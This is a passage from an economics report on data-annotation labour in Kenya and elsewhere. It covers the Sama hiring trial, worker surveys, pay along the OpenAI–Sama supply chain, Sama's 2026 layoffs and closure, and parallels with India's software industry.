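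| Women's monthly earnings | 10,214 | −100, not significant | +6,146 |
| Men's monthly earnings | 17,219 | +3,753, not significant | +4,398, significant only at the 10% level |
| Unemployment | 30% | −1 point, not significant | −10 points |
| Weekly hours of work | 27.3 | +0.7, not significant | +6.0 |

The percentages exaggerate the difference between women's and men's gains, because women in the control group earned much less than men. Women gained about 1,750 shillings a month more than men, which is well within the margin of error. Most of the referral group's gain came from having more work, since it worked 22% more hours than the controls and its average earnings per hour were only about 12% higher.

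Part of the referral group's earnings advantage also came from the pandemic. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced Covid restrictions in March 2020, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other people lost income. Among participants interviewed before then, the referral group earned about 27% more than the control group. The referral group also received about 1,000 shillings a month less in transfers from family and the government, so relatives benefited too.

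Training alone brought no significant lasting gain. At the first survey, the training-only group earned somewhat less than the controls on one measure. Atkin and colleagues think the course led people to hold out for technical jobs they couldn't get. By the final survey, most of the men seem to have given up waiting and found other work, but the women's earnings had not recovered in the same way. A government that trains thousands of annotators before any client wants them could therefore leave some of them worse off for a while.

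The trial gives stronger evidence that Sama jobs reduced unemployment than that they raised earnings. The researchers used the randomly assigned groups to separate the effect of working at Sama from the effect of the course. They estimated that having worked there lowered unemployment by 19 percentage points at the final survey and raised earnings by 4,932 shillings a month, but the margin of error for earnings runs from a loss of about 2,500 shillings to a gain of about 12,300.

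The first survey is less reliable than the second. About 91% of controls answered it, compared with about 62% of the referral group, many of whom were at work when the interviewers called. The interviewers later began calling outside working hours, and about 85% of both groups answered the second survey.

Sama was also the researchers' partner, and it recruited the applicants, taught the course and decided whom to hire. When a large client contract required more staff, Sama insisted for three months that everyone admitted to the course also get a referral, which is why the referral group is so large. The researchers compared people who had enrolled in the same month, so this should not have biased the results much. But Sama presented itself as having a social mission and paid well above the legal minimum, so a vendor that pays the minimum wage, or a platform that offers a few hours of work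 a week, might do much less for its workers.

### Former employees

At the final survey, 37% of the referral group worked at Sama and another 13%, or roughly 60 people, had worked there and left. Current employees earned 9,700 shillings a month more than the controls, and those who had left earned about 8,200 more. Atkin and colleagues suggest that other employers valued the former employees' experience at Sama. If so, an annotation job could lead to better work, contrary to the fear that annotators get stuck in annotation.

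But this comparison isn't randomised. The experiment assigned referrals at random, while Sama decided whom to hire, and most of those who left probably chose when to go. Capable applicants were more likely to pass the interviews and to receive better offers later, so they might have earned more than the average person in the control group even without working at Sama.

The trial's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. People whom Sama did not hire after a referral earned about 1,900 shillings less than the training-only group, although both groups had places on the same course. If Sama caused that gap by hiring the stronger half of the applicants, the people it hired would have earned about 1,900 shillings more than the training-only group even without the job. That would put them about 3,800 shillings above the controls, nearly half of the former employees' advantage.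 But the gap could easily be due to chance, and the calculation ignores differences between those who stayed at Sama and those who left.

Former employees were also only about 2 percentage points less likely than controls to be unemployed. Their high average therefore seems to combine some people who had found well-paid jobs with others who had no work.

A better test would randomise the work experience itself. Godlonton (2018), in *Employment Exposure*, did this in Malawi by randomly assigning young men different chances of getting a short-term job. She found large returns to the experience, especially among men who had scored poorly on a reading and arithmetic test. This makes it more plausible that a job at Sama has lasting benefits, although she did not study annotation work.

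### Jobs that reward schooling

According to one version of the resource curse, easy export income discourages education. Experiments on outsourcing in India suggest the opposite. *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (Jensen, 2012) studied villages around Delhi where hardly anyone knew about office outsourcing. The outsourced jobs, which included call-centre work, data entry and claims processing, usually required at least ten years of schooling and paid about twice as much as other jobs open to people with similar education.

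Jensen randomly chose 80 villages and sent recruiters to each once a year for three years. The recruiters told women about outsourcing jobs, ran practice interviews and helped with applications. Another 80 villages received no visits. By 2006, women aged 18 to 24 in the visited villages were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have an outsourcing job than those in the other villages. They were only 2.4 points more likely to have any paid job outside the family, so about half of the extra outsourcing workers would probably have had other paid work.

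School enrolment among girls aged 6 to 17 was 5.0 percentage points higher in the visited villages than in the others, where it was 76%. Boys' enrolment did not change, which makes sense because the recruiters helped only women. Girls' enrolment rose by about as much in families where no other adult had enough schooling for an outsourcing job, so extra income from a mother's or sister's new job can't explain the increase. Parents seem to have kept their daughters in school because they expected schooling to help them get jobs later. Young women in the visited villages also married and had children later.

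Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, used a natural experiment, meaning that they studied a change they did not arrange. They followed enrolment at Indian primary schools outside the largest technology cities as outsourcing centres opened nearby. Each new centre raised enrolment by about 5%, or seven children in an average school of 144. The effect extended only a few kilometres and was concentrated in English-language schools.

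*Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Oster and Millett, 2010), an earlier version of the same research, separates call centres from centres that do other office work, such as data entry. A new call centre raised enrolment in English-language schools by about 16% but did not raise it in schools that taught in local languages. The other centres raised enrolment by about 12% in English-language schools and about 9% in local-language schools. Annotation is more like data entry than telephone sales, so it might encourage more children to enrol than call centres did.

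Companies chose where to open these centres and might have preferred towns where schools were already growing. Oster and Millett checked for this and found no rise in enrolment in the years before a centre opened. A new road or housing estate built at the same time as a centre could still have affected the results. Jensen largely avoided this risk by choosing villages at random.

Export jobs can also draw students out of school. David Atkin, one of the economists who ran the Sama trial, found in earlier research on Mexico that roughly one student dropped out for every 25 jobs that new export factories created. Those factories hired teenagers who had not finished secondary school. Data work's effect on schooling is also likely to depend on its entry requirements. Sama requires a secondary-school certificate, which gives a 16-year-old a reason to stay in school that a platform open to anyone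 with a phone does not.

In the Sama trial, attendance on the course was 10 percentage points higher among people who could get a job at Sama afterwards, so the prospect of a job made them more willing to learn. At the final survey, people in the referral group were about as likely as controls to be studying, which suggests that the jobs did not draw many of them out of education. All of these studies measure what students and families do. The resource-curse argument also concerns governments that neglect schools because they can rely on oil revenue, and a trial among job-seekers can't test that.

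### A later Kenyan trial

A newer project in Nairobi could show whether Sama's results hold at other companies. The International Growth Centre, which funds research on developing economies, describes the trial in *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya*. The trial randomises which qualified applicants appear on the shortlists that a recruitment agency sends to export firms. The researchers plan to compare applicants' later employment, earnings, skills and promotions.

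The project has no published results. Oxford's Mind and Behaviour Research Group still lists it as being in "design and planning" and describes the claimed benefits of digital export jobs as "almost entirely untested", with call-centre work a partial exception. The project's vacancies are in the call-centre industry, so even good results would be only indirect evidence about annotation. *Using Digital Connectivity to Expand Global Job Opportunities for African Workers* (Khataza et al., 2026) describes another registered trial, which will offer African online freelancers mentoring and financial support but has no results yet.

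### From workers to a country

Suppose the whole difference in earnings between Sama's referral group and the controls came from the half who got jobs there. Each of them would have gained about 9,900 shillings a month, or roughly $95 at the exchange rate of the time. If 100,000 Kenyan annotators gained as much, the total would be

100,000 × $95 × 12 = $114 million a year

This gain is less than a third of their $361 million in pay, because many of them would have earned something elsewhere. It is about 0.08% of Kenya's GDP, so the jobs barely affect the national economy, even though a job can transform one person's finances.

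If the whole gain counted as rent, rent would be nearly a third of annotators' pay rather than the tenth assumed earlier. Even so, the threshold for institutions in Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's model would rise only from about 0.005 to 0.016.

Adding up individual gains can also give the wrong national total. If Sama has 200 vacancies and would fill them anyway, a referral only changes who gets them. Jensen makes this point about his own experiment, in which the recruiters created no jobs and the women they helped may have taken places from others. New contracts from abroad create jobs, and the benefits may spread further than a trial can measure. For example, when a shop assistant leaves for Sama, the shop may hire someone who was unemployed.

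Other national effects cancel out in a trial because they affect both groups. If annotation pushed up rents in Nairobi by 2%, the referral group and the controls would both pay more for housing, and the difference in their earnings wouldn't change. The two groups also share an exchange rate, a tax system and a government. The trial therefore can't detect Dutch disease or weaker institutions, however large the sample.

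The experiment also can't detect lock-in, because the researchers measured the progress of workers, not of companies. Development depends partly on whether local companies learn to make more valuable products. Sama's staff could have earned 37% more than their neighbours every year while the company went on labelling images for the same kind of client.

### Hiring and mass layoffs

Former employees' earnings in 2020 are a poor guide to what happens to workers after a mass layoff. The trial took place while Sama was expanding, and the last interviews were in 2020, about six years before the company's layoffs and closure. The participants who left during the trial did so at different times, and many may have had another job to go to. After a mass layoff, hundreds of people with the same skills look for work in the same city at the same time, and the employer that most wanted those skills is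 no longer hiring.

Sama's clients kept sending work throughout the pandemic lockdown. The results from that period therefore show that a remote job can protect workers when the local economy shuts down, but they don't show what happens when foreign clients stop buying.

Savings could help workers through a layoff. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research network specialising in randomised trials, reports that the referral group had 59% more savings than the controls. The difference was 7,724 shillings, about a quarter of a month's pay at Sama.

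## Surveys of data workers and maps of the supply chain

The Sama trial measured how one company's jobs affected workers in one city. Surveys cover many more employers and countries, and give more detail on contracts, fees and working hours. But most have no comparison group, so they can show what data workers earn but not what the same people would have earned elsewhere.

### How researchers find data workers

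Researchers can't draw a random sample of data workers, because no list of them exists. They look for workers on platforms, in offices and among activists instead, and each source has different kinds of workers.

Tubaro and colleagues varied their methods by country. In France, in 2018 and 2019, they collected 908 questionnaires from workers on a local platform and held 92 interviews. In Madagascar, between 2020 and 2022, they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people, including 180 workers, and observed four companies in Antananarivo. They reached Venezuelans in the same period through two large international platforms, as part of a survey of 2,428 people in Spain and Latin America. They warn that these differences in method rule out strict comparisons between countries.

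Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union from August 2024 to March 2025. Union members helped write the questionnaire and sent it out through their own network. Of the 81 people who answered, 78 were content moderators and the other three only labelled data. Nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. The survey is therefore mainly about moderators at one Nairobi company, although the accompanying map covers the whole continent.

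About 83% of the respondents were unemployed. People who have lost a job have more reason to answer a union's questions, so this figure could be far from the true one. If half of everyone who had done this work were unemployed, and they were five times as likely to respond as the others, the unemployed share of respondents would be

5 / (5 + 1) = 83%

Pidoux and colleagues call their survey exploratory and don't claim that it represents the industry.

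For *Data Work in Egypt*, researchers posted a survey as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024 and received 639 complete responses. They later held ten online focus groups with 26 people. People who log in often were more likely to see the task, so the survey may overstate typical hours and earnings. It also leaves out data workers in offices and people who have quit the platforms.

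The 2026 GIZ series on South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa draws on consultations, expert interviews and earlier research. Without a new survey of workers, it can show what kinds of abuse occur but not how common they are. The survey in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) has a sampling problem similar to the union's, because it reached its 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective.

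Confidentiality agreements make this research harder. Two thirds of those who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about problems at work mentioned strict agreements, and 83% mentioned fear of reprisals for speaking up. Participants in GIZ's consultations said such agreements discourage people from discussing even their health. Workers who stay silent may have worse jobs than those who respond, or better ones that they don't want to lose, so surveys could make conditions look either better or worse than they are.

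### Graduates on short contracts

Data workers are usually young and well educated. In the Egyptian survey, 74% were aged 18 to 34, and about 60% had a science or technical degree. Malagasy companies mostly hired recent graduates, many fluent in French, when Tubaro and colleagues visited in 2020–22. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) also found high levels of education among 220 workers in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela, surveyed in 2021–22, and 477 in Brazil, surveyed in 2023.

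Much of the work needs little of this education. According to Zawya, the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD warned in its 2025 technology report that science and engineering graduates in Kenya and India often end up labelling text and images. One engineer in an Egyptian focus group wondered whether to leave their degree off their profile to get more tasks. This doesn't show that platforms are drawing these people away from engineering. Only about 12% of the Egyptian respondents held a job that employers would usually consider highly skilled, so for most the alternative was probably another job that made little use of a degree.

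Hours differ greatly between platforms and offices. Egyptian platform workers averaged 12.3 hours a week in 2024, and nearly half had another job. In France, slightly over two thirds of platform workers also did other work in 2018–19. Venezuelans depended on platforms more than anyone else in Tubaro and colleagues' Latin American sample. Office staff usually work full time or longer. In the African survey, 44% of respondents had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% said they worked that long.

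Platform workers are independent contractors, so they generally have no guaranteed wage or paid leave. Office workers have employment contracts, but often short ones. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts lasted, 24% had contracts of less than three months, 35% had contracts of six to twelve months, and 11% had no contract. Almost all of the contracts under three months were at Sama, where 18 of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed at least three times also worked. Some workers evidently stayed for a long time without gaining a secure job. GIZ reports that some Kenyan employers time contracts to end before workers qualify for regular benefits.

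Malagasy companies also often paid late. They used short contracts because foreign demand rose and fell, and such contracts move part of the risk of losing a client from the company to its staff.

### Pay and local wages

Few pay figures are recent, and most of the detailed ones are old. The table combines the surveys with two other sources. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a *Time* magazine investigation, draws on payslips and contracts from Sama's work for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *GENDIS* (2026), an academic dataset of labelled YouTube comments, lists the pay of its nine annotators.

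| Workers | Date | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform workers, Egypt | 2024 (history) | $59 a month; about $1.22 an hour | Minimum wage of $147 a month; average wage of $1.01 an hour |
| Mostly former moderators, Kenya | 2024–25 survey, mostly about earlier jobs (history) | 59% earned $251–500 a month | National average of $590 a month |
| Sama's labellers for OpenAI, Kenya | 2021–22 (history) | $1.32–2.00 an hour after tax; $1.46–3.74 according to Sama | Minimum for a Nairobi receptionist of $1.52 an hour |
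| Office workers, Madagascar | 2020–22 (history) | Similar to other local outsourcing jobs | Wages rose more slowly than prices |
| Platform workers, Venezuela | 2020–22 (history) | $0.50–1.50 per 1,000 captchas; $3–5 for a set of selfies | Platform income often higher than local wages |
| Annotators on an academic project | Published 2026 | India, $4.40 a day; Nigeria, $8.60; Kenya, $10.47–13.92 | Consultant rates set for each country |

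Platform workers surveyed in Egypt earned on average only 40% of the minimum wage per month, but their average hourly earnings were about a fifth above the national average. Dividing monthly earnings by the reported hours gives a slightly lower rate, about $1.10, which is still above the national average. The main difficulty was a shortage of paid work. Nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had earned more than $300. Three quarters said they needed the money to pay their bills.

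The share of the Egyptian workers' pay that is rent depends on what they could otherwise have earned. If that was the average wage of $1.01, about 17% of their hourly pay would be rent. If they had no other way to earn money in those hours, the share would be much larger.

Most of the former moderators in Kenya had earned less than the national average, but roughly two to four times as much as the control group in the Sama trial. The control group, which included people without work as well as people in informal jobs, averaged about $129 a month at the final survey.

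The legal minimum is just as hard to establish, because Kenya sets different minimums for different occupations. The trial's figures for pay at Sama imply a formal minimum of around $120 a month. Perrigo found that junior labellers on the OpenAI project received about twice that minimum, or $240 a month, including a bonus for handling explicit material. But this was less than the minimum for a receptionist, which would have come to about $274 for 20 nine-hour shifts.

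More recent reports are less precise. UNCTAD's 2025 report mentions workdays of up to ten hours at less than $2 an hour. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), reported from Nairobi in March, says that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. The two accounts may describe different workers, since a full shift in an office pays more than a few tasks on a platform.

Pay for similar work also varies between poor countries. The *GENDIS* project paid its Kenyan annotators between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much per day as its Indian ones to label comments in the same way. The Indian annotators were students and the Kenyans were graduates, which may explain part of the gap. The project was also tiny and used an institution's pay scale. Still, the pattern fits Lewis's argument that such wages depend on what workers could earn locally, not on what they produce.

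*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that platforms gave Venezuelans higher and steadier incomes than local jobs, because they paid in hard currency while the country was in crisis. Yet Venezuelans did some of the worst-paid tasks, such as solving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. One platform temporarily limited them to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. The paper attributes the quality problems to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. If this is right, poor infrastructure kept Venezuelans out of better-paid work, and the low pay made it harder for them to buy better equipment.

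### Mapping the companies

To map the industry in Africa, union members listed the companies they knew, and Pidoux and colleagues gathered information about them from corporate websites. Of the 17 companies they found, six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Client information was available for only seven companies, and most of the work traced was for American and European clients. Exceptions include Realm Digital, which serves South African banks and retailers.

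The map is useful for finding companies but not for counting workers. It lists Africashore as having 3,047,956 employees, nearly as many as there are wage jobs in Kenya's modern sector. Its figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya look like worldwide totals for their parent groups. It also omits some workers, because some companies describe data work as "call centre services" and give annotators contracts as customer service representatives.

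A company's location may also reveal little about where the money goes. Tubaro and colleagues traced one job, in 2018–19, in which a French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The assistant's American developer bought the work from a Chinese platform, which advertised it on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor did the recruiting, and an Italian one managed the work from day to day. If each of the four intermediaries had kept 20% of what it received, the worker would have got

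0.8⁴ = 41%

of the developer's payment. The actual percentages are unknown.

### From the client's payment to the worker's wage

OpenAI's contracts with Sama show both ends of the supply chain, which is rare. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts for Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. About three dozen people worked on the project in Nairobi.

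| | Amount per hour | Share of OpenAI's payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 | 100% |
| Junior labeller's take-home pay | $1.32–1.44 | 11–12% |
| Quality analyst's take-home pay | Up to $2.00 | Up to 16% |
| Take-home pay according to Sama | $1.46–3.74 | 12–30% |
| Everything else | $8.76–11.18 | 70–89% |

Sama told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered infrastructure, salaries and benefits, including those of the analysts and team leaders. It would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. If a team had ten labellers who took home $1.40 an hour, one analyst on $2.00 and one leader on $3.74, their combined take-home pay would be $19.74 an hour. If Sama charged only for the labellers' time, that would be about 16% of the $125 an hour it received.

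Some of the remaining 84% paid for taxes, benefits, counselling and an office in Nairobi, and much of that money would have stayed in Kenya. Some presumably paid for sales and management at Sama's headquarters in San Francisco. The split between these costs and profit is undisclosed. The project was small and unusually distressing, and Sama ended it eight months early, so its price may not be typical of image labelling.

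A comparison with American pay suggests that OpenAI saved less than the gap in wages. GIZ cites 2023 reporting that contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour for tasks that supported ChatGPT. OpenAI's full payment for an hour of work in Nairobi was only 17% lower, but the Kenyan workers earned between a seventh and an eleventh as much as the Americans. Hiring American contractors also involves overheads, so OpenAI probably saved more than 17%. Even so, much of the difference in pay went to costs and margins between OpenAI and the workers.

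This affects the earlier estimate for Kenya, which assumed that outsourcing companies charged clients twice what they paid their staff. If they charged six times staff pay, the low end of the ratio in Perrigo's documents, clients would pay about $2.2 billion a year for the work of 100,000 annotators, or 1.6% of Kenya's GDP. But the effect on Kenya's economy, such as higher rents in Nairobi, depends on how much of that money reaches the country rather than staying in San Francisco, and nobody outside the companies can calculate that from one hourly rate.

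Even less is known about how platforms divide a payment. Many Egyptians in the 2024 survey worked on UHRS, a Microsoft system that people can join only through vendors such as Clickworker. One worker said the money moved from UHRS to Clickworker, stayed there for 39 days, then went to PayPal and reached the worker's card at the start of the following month. The card cost 120 Egyptian pounds, about $2.50, a noticeable sum for someone earning less than $30 a month. Another 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt. Venezuelans also paid brokers to convert their earnings. These fees reduce the workers' share further, but the size of the first deduction, between Microsoft's payment and the worker's account, is undisclosed.

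### Promotion and new skills

Surveys give no reliable figure for how many annotators become supervisors or engineers, or start their own companies. In *Hidden Underbelly of the Silicon Valley*, Okinyi, Mathenge and Anwar say that workers' movement between occupations has been little studied, although their own research draws on one of the largest surveys of data workers in Kenya and Uganda.

Some data workers advance. Mophat Okinyi was a labeller and quality analyst at Sama between 2019 and 2022. In Madagascar and Egypt, Tubaro and colleagues found limited career progression for workers whom both the local company and its foreign client trusted. The Malagasy graduates they met hoped that data work would help them get a better job. In the African survey, 68% of those who answered the question on problems at work mentioned limited opportunities for advancement.

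Labelling teams have few leadership posts, which limits promotion even when managers want to encourage it. The OpenAI project had about 36 people in three teams. If each team had one leader, only three people, or about 8% of the staff, could be leaders at any one time. A company can promote more people than that only if it keeps growing or its leaders keep leaving.

Data workers who start businesses don't necessarily move on to more advanced work. Some Malagasy workers with good reputations on international platforms became intermediaries, taking on more tasks than they could finish and passing them to friends and relatives. They ran these small operations from living rooms or internet cafés without formally employing anyone, and the tasks stayed the same.

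Workers also learn skills that nobody formally recognises. Venezuelan workers wrote scripts to get around task quotas and automated repetitive steps. These are useful programming skills, but the workers could hardly tell the platforms about them, because they had broken the platforms' rules.

The industry's account is more optimistic. Oxford Economics, in its December 2025 report published by Scale AI, presents annotation as a possible route into AI jobs. It surveyed 914 people in the United States who worked on Scale's platform, Outlier. Three quarters hoped to use their new skills in later AI or technology jobs, and 64% thought the work offered good opportunities for progression. Half wanted a job in AI, computing or software.

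The survey recorded these hopes but didn't follow people to see whether they came true. The respondents also had more professional experience than most workers in supplier countries. Among those with other jobs or businesses, 48% were mid-career and 32% held senior positions. Scale's current contractors and a union's mostly jobless contacts are very different samples, so their opposite views on promotion are unsurprising. A better study would follow everyone who started annotation work in a given year, including those who left, and record their jobs five years later.

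### What local companies learn

A country could also benefit if its outsourcing companies gained technical knowledge, even if few annotators were promoted. The Malagasy and Egyptian companies in Tubaro and colleagues' research often kept clients for up to a few years, trained their staff and checked the quality of the work. Longer relationships give a company more chance to learn what its clients need. GIZ notes that specialised companies, such as Sama and Nepal-based CloudFactory, train workers for particular kinds of annotation and develop their own software to manage complicated projects.

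But a company can do essential work for an AI product without learning how to build one. Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched footage from "smart" cameras in some French shops and raised the alarm when they saw shoplifting, which the cameras were supposed to detect automatically. Their employer's client owned the brand and the relationship with the shops.

Mohammad Amir Anwar, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, studies such relationships as value chains. Between 2014 and 2019, he and Mark Graham interviewed more than 200 workers, outsourcing managers, officials and others in South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and Kenya. In Social Europe, they call the results a snapshot of how African workers fit into the production of digital services. A snapshot can show where companies stand in the chain, but not whether they later moved up. Tubaro uses Anwar's later work to explain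 why conditions can be poor even in conventional companies with employment contracts. Neither the worker nor the local employer can get a share of the AI developer's profits, and the employer has to compete with other suppliers on price. A company in that position has little money to spend on engineers.

Large contractors can also find it hard to move into more valuable work. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, examines why the technology company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020. One reason was bad publicity about its moderation centre in Arizona. Another was that Cognizant could not take on more valuable work, because Meta controlled the software moderators used and closely managed their work. In Hyderabad, most of Cognizant's moderators transferred to another large contractor. Ahmad argues that such transfers rarely bring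 workers better conditions or new skills.

A client's control of the software is the kind of specific obstacle that Lall thought dependency theorists should identify. However, one company's exit from moderation is limited evidence about annotation, and it's hard to separate the effect of Meta's control from that of the bad publicity. Cognizant also had other businesses, so the contract blocked its progress but didn't prevent it from leaving. A small company in Nairobi with only one large client would have had much more trouble leaving.

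## Case histories of moving up and losing the work

Sama, the best-known annotation company in Nairobi, was not small and had more than one client, but it was closing down within seven months of losing a large contract with Meta. Indian software companies also began with routine work for foreign clients, but grew into an industry that employs millions of people. Case histories like these can follow a supplier over decades, while the surveys and the Sama trial could not.

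### Sama in Nairobi

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as Samasource, a non-profit that found digital work for poor people. It later became a for-profit company with headquarters in San Francisco. Donors paid for much of its early growth. The Rockefeller Foundation gave it about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). Vota, who once promoted this kind of work, describes the plan as a ladder, in which young people would learn skills at Sama and leave for better jobs, and others would take their places.

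In 2017 Sama said it wanted workers to move on within two years, and that their incomes rose fourfold after four years. The evidence for such claims was weak. A 2016 audit by the charity evaluator ImpactMatters found that only 32% of a sample of former workers had completed the follow-up survey. Clients told researchers that the social benefit was "the cherry on top", so Sama still had to compete on price and quality.

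Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, a job that employed about 1,500 people. Sama later moderated Facebook posts as well. In 2019 it dismissed Daniel Motaung, who had led an attempt to unionise the moderators, and told him in the dismissal letter that he had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Whatever the reason, the letter suggests that managers were already worried about losing this client.

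Two smaller contracts ended without threatening the company. When Sama gave up its work for OpenAI in early 2022, it moved most of the three dozen or so labellers to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs. In January 2023 it announced that it would leave content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs. That was around 3% of its staff according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, and implies a workforce of nearly 6,700. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers on working conditions, put Sama's East African workforce at just over 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Either Sama had shrunk by half or the earlier total included people Fairwork did not count.

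Fairwork also describes how Sama passed the risk of losing a client on to its staff. Contracts lasted as long as the client's project, and nobody had a permanent one. Between projects, Sama "benched" workers, who waited for a new contract without wages or benefits. After Sama refused to allow site visits or a company-wide survey, Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, some of whom it found through unions. The interviews show that benching happened but not how often.

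In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months after the newspapers published the story, Meta ended its contract with Sama. It said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputes, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. Sama tried to keep the work but failed, and on 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

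Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. If everyone made redundant earned that amount, the lost pay would come to

1,108 × $238 × 12 = $3.2 million a year

This is about 0.002% of Kenya's GDP, so the loss would not show up in the country's economic statistics. It was far more serious for the workers. Kenyan law entitles redundant employees to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, or about one month's wages for someone with two years at Sama.

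In April, Sama said it would continue annotation and AI model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets, based on a letter to creditors that gave lawsuits as the reason.

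The letter gives the company's own explanation, and the effects of the lawsuits are hard to separate from those of the lost contract. Sama might have survived either problem alone, but legal claims can deter lenders and new clients, and a company that has just lost a third of its Kenyan work has less money for lawyers. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, wrote in April that Sama's past in moderation was still affecting how clients judged the risk of hiring it.

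Kenya may have lost fewer jobs than Sama did. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* mentions reports that Majorel, a rival outsourcing company, would replace Sama. These reports may be based on a confusion between the smart-glasses contract and the moderation work, which Majorel took over in Nairobi in 2023. The moderation work did not stay in Kenya either, and by 2025 Majorel was moderating for Meta in Accra, Ghana.

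### One buyer or one commodity

Countries that depend on a single commodity are also exposed to sudden losses, but if one buyer refuses a shipload of copper, the mine can sell it to another at the world price. A fall in that price hurts every copper exporter, but a mine that still covers its running costs can keep selling. When Meta stopped sending footage, Sama had no other buyer for those hours of labelling.

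Having many clients protects a company from such losses as long as they don't all leave at once. Suppose each client has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. A company that earns 37% of its revenue from one client has at least a 10% chance of losing more than a third of its revenue. A company with 33 equal clients would have to lose 11 of them to lose a third, and if their decisions are independent the chance is

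P = Σₖ₌₁₁³³ C(33, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³³⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. Both companies expect to lose 10% of their revenue in an average year, but only the first is likely to face a loss that could close it.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that developers cut their orders independently. If a new model can label street photographs, every developer that buys such labels may cut its orders in the same year. A country can also be less diversified than its companies appear to be. For example, ten outsourcing companies in Nairobi would offer the city little protection if they all worked for Meta.

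Large intermediaries in rich countries can lose clients just as suddenly. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the American labelling company Scale AI. Afterwards, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Scale's clients worried that Meta might learn about their research. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Unlike Sama, which had no comparable investor, Scale had Meta's money to help it adjust.

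Governments that rely on oil can save some of the income in good years or agree prices in advance. Nobody sells insurance against the end of an annotation contract, but governments earn so little from annotation that they hardly need it.

### A platform leaves

Online platforms can withdraw even faster than an outsourcing company can lay people off, because they have no offices to close or employees to make redundant. In March 2024, Scale AI's platform Remotasks stopped giving work to people in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Workers learned of it by email and soon lost access to their accounts. The news site Rest of World reported that the company was dropping whole countries without explanation. As independent contractors, the workers had no right to redundancy pay.

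When a platform bans a whole country, careful workers there cannot protect themselves. If it finds that many accounts in Kenya are fraudulent, closing every Kenyan account may be cheaper than checking each one, and good annotators then lose their income because of what strangers did. The temporary limit on Venezuelans' share of tasks had the same drawback. An outsourcing company can at least build a reputation separate from its country's.

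Annotation continued in Kenya after Remotasks withdrew, as offices such as Sama's stayed open. But the withdrawal undermines the idea that experience on a platform gradually makes a worker secure, because someone with three years of good ratings on Remotasks couldn't take them to another platform.

### From contract programming to research centres

India's software industry began with work that was nearly as routine as annotation. Tata Consultancy Services, founded in 1968, started programming for American clients in the 1970s. Many Indian companies sent programmers to work at clients' offices abroad, a practice that critics called "body shopping". The clients decided what to build, and the programmers wrote or repaired the code.

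Several events helped India's software industry move up to more skilled work. IBM left India in 1978 after a dispute over foreign-ownership rules, and local engineers took over maintaining many kinds of computer. Texas Instruments opened a chip-design centre in Bangalore in 1985 with its own satellite link, which showed other companies that engineers in India could do advanced work for a foreign firm. From 1991 the government set up software parks where smaller exporters could share satellite links and claim tax exemptions.

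In the late 1990s, companies worldwide needed to repair programs that stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. The repairs were tedious, but they introduced Indian companies to large foreign clients. A programmer who repairs a bank's payment system has to learn how the bank handles payments, which gives the bank a reason to hire the programmer's employer for its next project. Indian companies went on to maintain entire systems and then to design them. An annotator who draws boxes on isolated photographs learns much less about the client's business.

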